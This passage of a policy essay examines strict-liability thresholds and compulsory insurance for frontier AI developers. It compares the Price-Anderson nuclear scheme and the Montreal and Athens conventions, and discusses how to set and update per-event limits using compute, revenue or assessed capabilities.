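Developers could also pay victims directly. In 2025 Trout thought Alphabet, Microsoft, Meta and Amazon would clearly survive a sudden US$20 billion bill, since each had net assets in the hundreds of billions, while many start-ups would probably go bankrupt. He was unsure about OpenAI and Anthropic, which might be able to raise the money if their investors did not panic. In 2024 he had treated developers' inability to pay damages as the main reason to require insurance. A year later he concluded, to his surprise, that the race for market share, overconfidence and underinvestment in shared safety research mattered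 more.

Trout's figures for the start-ups are already out of date. He put Anthropic's annualized revenue at about US$2 billion, and *Anthropic revenue run rate tops $65 billion, source says* (Reuters, 2026) put it above US$65 billion at the end of July. At rates like these, US$2 billion is less than two weeks' revenue and US$20 billion is three or four months'. But revenue is not spare cash, and Trout cites a report that OpenAI lost US$5 billion in 2024. The US$200 billion lower tier for a million deaths would take about three years' revenue from either company.

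Trout would not let developers meet an insurance requirement through a captive, a subsidiary that insures only its parent. He accepts that the largest companies could pay this way, but objects that a captive has no independent reason to inspect its owner or refuse to cover it. This objection is sound if the requirement is meant to make developers more careful, but a rich developer's own assets would be enough if the only aim is to ensure that victims receive lower-tier compensation.

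### How nuclear operators share the cost

Trout's proposals draw on the Price-Anderson Act of 1957, which governs compensation for accidents at American nuclear plants. At the time, insurers could offer only US$60 million per reactor, so the government promised another US$500 million. Operators paid for that promise at a rate based on the reactor's power.

The money now comes in two layers:

- Each large plant site has had to carry US$500 million of insurance since January 2024.
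- If an accident costs more, the operator of every large reactor in the country, including those that had nothing to do with it, owes up to about US$166 million per reactor.

With roughly 95 reactors, the second layer totals almost US$16 billion. Operators pay it in yearly instalments of no more than about US$25 million per reactor, so the money could take more than six years to arrive, but nobody has to set it aside beforehand. As more reactors opened, this layer replaced the government's indemnity for large plants, which ended in 1982. Liability is capped at the top of the second layer, and Congress has committed to consider what else victims need.

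The second layer would be much harder to copy. If six frontier developers had to raise the same US$16 billion, each would owe about US$2.6 billion for another company's disaster. Alphabet might be able to pay that, but a smaller rival might not. Developers would also be likely to lose their ability to pay just when victims needed the money, because several depend on investors, who might withdraw from the whole industry after a catastrophe. An electricity company, by contrast, can keep selling power after someone else's accident, and regulators often let it recover costs from its customers.

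Shared liability gives companies a reason to monitor one another. Nuclear plant operators must belong to the Institute of Nuclear Power Operations, which inspects plants, to join the industry's mutual insurer. Trout writes that when one utility ignored the institute's warnings, the institute went to the company's board and the government regulator, which led to the dismissal of the chief executive and chief operating officer. Frontier AI developers have no industry body with that kind of power over them.

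When damages exceed what companies can pay, governments usually cover the rest. Tran questions whether they should promise to do so for AI, because vaccines and energy are clearer public goods than a private company's model. That is a fair doubt, but a government that makes no promise may still have to help the victims, without having collected a fee for it.

### A sum per victim, a sum per event, or a ceiling

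The Athens Convention of 1974, which covers sea passengers, now has its own version of the two tiers. IMO's *Athens Convention relating to the Carriage of Passengers and their Luggage* gives the original limit as 46,666 SDR for a death or injury. Centre for International Law's *2002 Protocol to the Athens Convention* (2002) reproduces the revised text, in force since 2014. For a shipping incident, the carrier is strictly liable up to 250,000 SDR per passenger (about US$333,000), unless the cause was war, an exceptional natural event or a third party's deliberate act. Above that sum, it is liable unless it proves it was not at fault. Article 7 caps the total at 400,000 SDR (about US$533,000) per passenger, though a state may set a higher ceiling or none.

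"Shipping incident" means a shipwreck, capsizing, collision, stranding, explosion, fire or defect in the ship. For anything else, such as a fall on a wet deck, passengers have to prove fault. A defect includes a failure to comply with safety regulations for equipment such as lifeboats and steering gear, so breaking a safety rule can bring a claim under the stricter regime. An AI statute could likewise make a developer that broke a specific rule on isolating dangerous tests owe the lower tier, without any argument over whether the event was an "accident".

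The Protocol also requires the carrier to have insurance of at least 250,000 SDR per passenger and lets passengers claim directly from the insurer. The insurer's liability is capped at that amount, even if the carrier owes more. This would suit AI developers, because it limits what the insurer must pay while keeping the developer's own assets at risk above the cap.

The next table compares four designs for an event in which each victim has lost US$2 million. In each cell, the first figure is what a developer owes if it can prove it took care, and the second is what it owes if it cannot. The per-event sums of US$500 million and US$20 billion are illustrative.

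| Design | 10 victims | 1,000 victims | 100,000 victims |
|---|---|---|---|
| Montreal: US$202,500 per victim, no ceiling | US$2 million / 20 million | US$203 million / 2 billion | US$20 billion / 200 billion |
| US$500 million per event, no ceiling | US$20 million / 20 million | US$500 million / 2 billion | US$500 million / 200 billion |
| Athens: US$333,000 per victim, ceiling of US$533,000 per victim | US$3 million / 5 million | US$333 million / 533 million | US$33 billion / 53 billion |
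| US$500 million per event, ceiling of US$20 billion per event | US$20 million / 20 million | US$500 million / 2 billion | US$500 million / 20 billion |

The Athens ceiling would be a poor choice for AI. It would compensate each family for about a quarter of its loss, even when the developer was careless. Total liability would still grow with the number of victims, so insurers' exposure would have no limit. A ceiling on the whole event would limit that exposure, but under the last design a developer whose carelessness killed 100,000 people would owe a tenth of the damage.

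Governments have had to add a limit per event to the Athens rules. Treaty Database's *Protocol of 2002 to the Athens Convention* (2002) includes a reservation by Denmark for certain risks, mainly war and terrorism. For these, the carrier owes the lower of 250,000 SDR per passenger and 340 million SDR per ship. The per-ship limit applies when more than 1,360 passengers have full claims. If all 5,000 passengers on a cruise ship had full claims, each would receive at most 68,000 SDR.

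The figures support the approach of the 2009 treaty on ground damage. A developer would be liable up to a fixed sum per event regardless of fault, and without limit if it was negligent. Small groups of victims would recover in full without a dispute over negligence, and insurers would know the size of the lower tier. A sum near US$500 million would match the first nuclear layer and what Trout thought insurers might just be persuaded to offer. It would also pay in full for 250 deaths at US$2 million each. But if a careful developer's model contributed to 100,000 deaths, the sum would provide US$5,000 per death, and only a public fund could make up the difference.

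### Losses without injury

A per-person threshold suits losses of broadly similar size. Losses from death and injury vary a great deal, but financial losses can vary even more, from the price of a cinema ticket to the value of a company. Suppose a model's mistake destroys US$100 million. With a threshold of US$202,500 per claimant, the developer would be strictly liable for about 0.2 per cent of the loss if all the money belonged to one hospital group, but for all of it if 100,000 people lost US$1,000 each.

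The Montreal Convention has separate figures for injury and property. For cargo, ICAO lists a limit of 26 SDR per kilogram. Data has no comparable unit, because a set sum per stolen record would provide the same compensation for a newsletter subscription as for a psychiatric file.

A total for each event avoids this problem. A statute could set separate totals for injury and for financial loss, as shipping law does in limiting a shipowner's liability, so that many business claims don't use up the money for the injured.

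Any sum per event depends on what counts as one event. Trout and colleagues point out that billions of dollars depended on whether the attacks on the two World Trade Center towers were one event or two, and they raise the same question about errors that all stem from one bad dataset. Suppose such a dataset causes a model to recommend wrong doses at forty hospitals over six months. With a threshold of US$500 million, the lower tier could reach US$500 million if a court finds one event, and US$20 billion if it finds forty. Time and place are of little help in deciding how many events there were. A statute could instead treat harm from the same defect as one event until the developer knew of the defect and had a reasonable time to fix it. Harm after that would count as a new event, so delaying a fix could increase what the developer owes.

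### What could replace aircraft mass?

The 2009 treaty on damage to people on the ground sets its liability limits by the aircraft's mass. Mass works because it is public, is fixed before the flight, and rises with the damage a crash can do. A developer's computing power, revenue and test results each have some of these qualities.

Computing power is the easiest threshold to measure before a model's release. California's SB 53 already covers models trained with more than 10<sup>26</sup> arithmetic operations. But better methods keep reducing the number of operations needed for a given ability. Trout (2024) suggests in *Insuring Uninsurable Risks from AI* that an agency measure "effective compute" by multiplying the operations by a factor for more efficient algorithms. If new methods achieved the same result with a quarter of the operations, the factor would be four. He proposes that developers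 pay the government a fee based on effective compute for each training run.

Trout also notes that the old nuclear fee depended only on a plant's maximum power, so it gave operators no reason to run the plant more carefully. This matters less for a threshold, because under the Montreal structure most of the incentive to take care comes from the upper tier. The measure that sets the threshold only has to keep the lower tier roughly in line with the possible harm.

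Revenue is easy to audit, and Illinois uses it to decide which developers need an annual safety audit. It reflects how widely people use a company's models and how much the company can pay. It is a poor measure of danger, because a profitable translation service could face a higher threshold than a small laboratory with a model that can design pathogens, and an open-weight model may earn its developer nothing.

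A model's assessed capabilities come closest to what a legislature wants to know. In April 2026 Anthropic announced Claude Mythos Preview, which can find and exploit unknown flaws in every major operating system and browser. According to Trout and colleagues, Mozilla used the model to ship 423 security fixes for Firefox that month, compared with 258 in all of 2025. A scale based on tests of hacking ability could have put the model in a high band before its release, regardless of its training cost.

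Developers run many of these tests themselves, so if a higher score raises the limit of the lower tier, a developer gains by testing half-heartedly. The statute could reverse this incentive by using effective compute to put each model in a band. The developer could then move the model to a lower band only if outside testers showed that it lacked the dangerous abilities, so careless testing would leave the developer with the higher limit. The assessment would need repeating, because users can give a model new tools after release.

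### Keeping the figure up to date

The Montreal threshold is reviewed every five years and follows consumer prices, and Congress chose the same index and interval for the second nuclear layer. This suits industries whose accidents change little from decade to decade. Trout and colleagues report that the length of the tasks AI agents can complete alone is doubling about every four months. Even if that pace slows sharply, a rise of 10 or 15 per cent in consumer prices would be almost useless for estimating how much harm the models of 2031 could do.

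Each of the other possible indices has a flaw:

- *Insurance capacity* would keep the lower tier payable, but capacity shrinks after a disaster. In September 2001, aviation insurers gave airlines seven days' notice that they were cancelling cover for war and terrorism damage to people on the ground, and then offered only US$50 million of it. Governments had to step in to keep aircraft flying.
- *Industry revenue* can move too fast. Trout gives OpenAI's revenue for 2024 as US$3.7 billion. If the recent report of nearly US$70 billion is right, a threshold of US$500 million linked to it would have grown to more than US$9 billion in two years, although an annual total and a current rate are not strictly comparable.
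- *Observed losses* are the most relevant, but a year or more can pass before insurers learn from a claim, and catastrophes are too rare to provide an average.

The Athens Protocol uses several of these together. Under Article 23, a committee of member states considers the damage from past incidents, changes in the value of money, and the effect on the cost of insurance. The committee can raise the limits only by a two-thirds vote, by no more than 6 per cent a year compounded, and never beyond three times the original figures. This combination of factors is a better model for AI than the timetable, because the process takes at least three and a half years, which is far too slow.

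An AI statute could raise the threshold with prices every year and have a regulator review it every two years against the Athens factors, with a limit on the size of each change. Little of the data the regulator would need exists yet. Trout and colleagues recommend that insurers report their AI cover separately, as American regulators already require for cyber insurance, and that governments require companies to disclose severe AI incidents. To prevent cover from ending at a week's notice, the statute could copy the Athens rule that compulsory insurance cannot ordinarily end until three months after the authorities are notified.

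Developers and insurers would know most about the risks, but both have an interest in a low figure. Trout designed a method for setting the government's fees that would still use such people's knowledge. Each year, experts would estimate the chance that a model of a given size causes a given disaster and predict how the other experts will answer. An answer would earn more money if it was more common than the group predicted, which in theory rewards honest reporting. The government could leave out a developer's own answer when calculating that developer's fee. The method works only if respondents expect most of the others to be honest. It also never checks their answers against actual disasters, so it would miss a mistake that all the experts shared. A regulator could take the results into account but should still make the decision itself.

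The statute must also specify which threshold applies to an older model. In aviation, the threshold depends on the date of the flight. For a model that runs on the developer's own servers, the natural equivalent is the date of the harm, because the developer can withdraw the model if a higher threshold makes it too risky to keep. The developer of an open-weight model cannot recall the copies, so the threshold on the day of publication would be fairer to that developer. Different strict-liability thresholds could then apply to two people harmed on the same day by different models.
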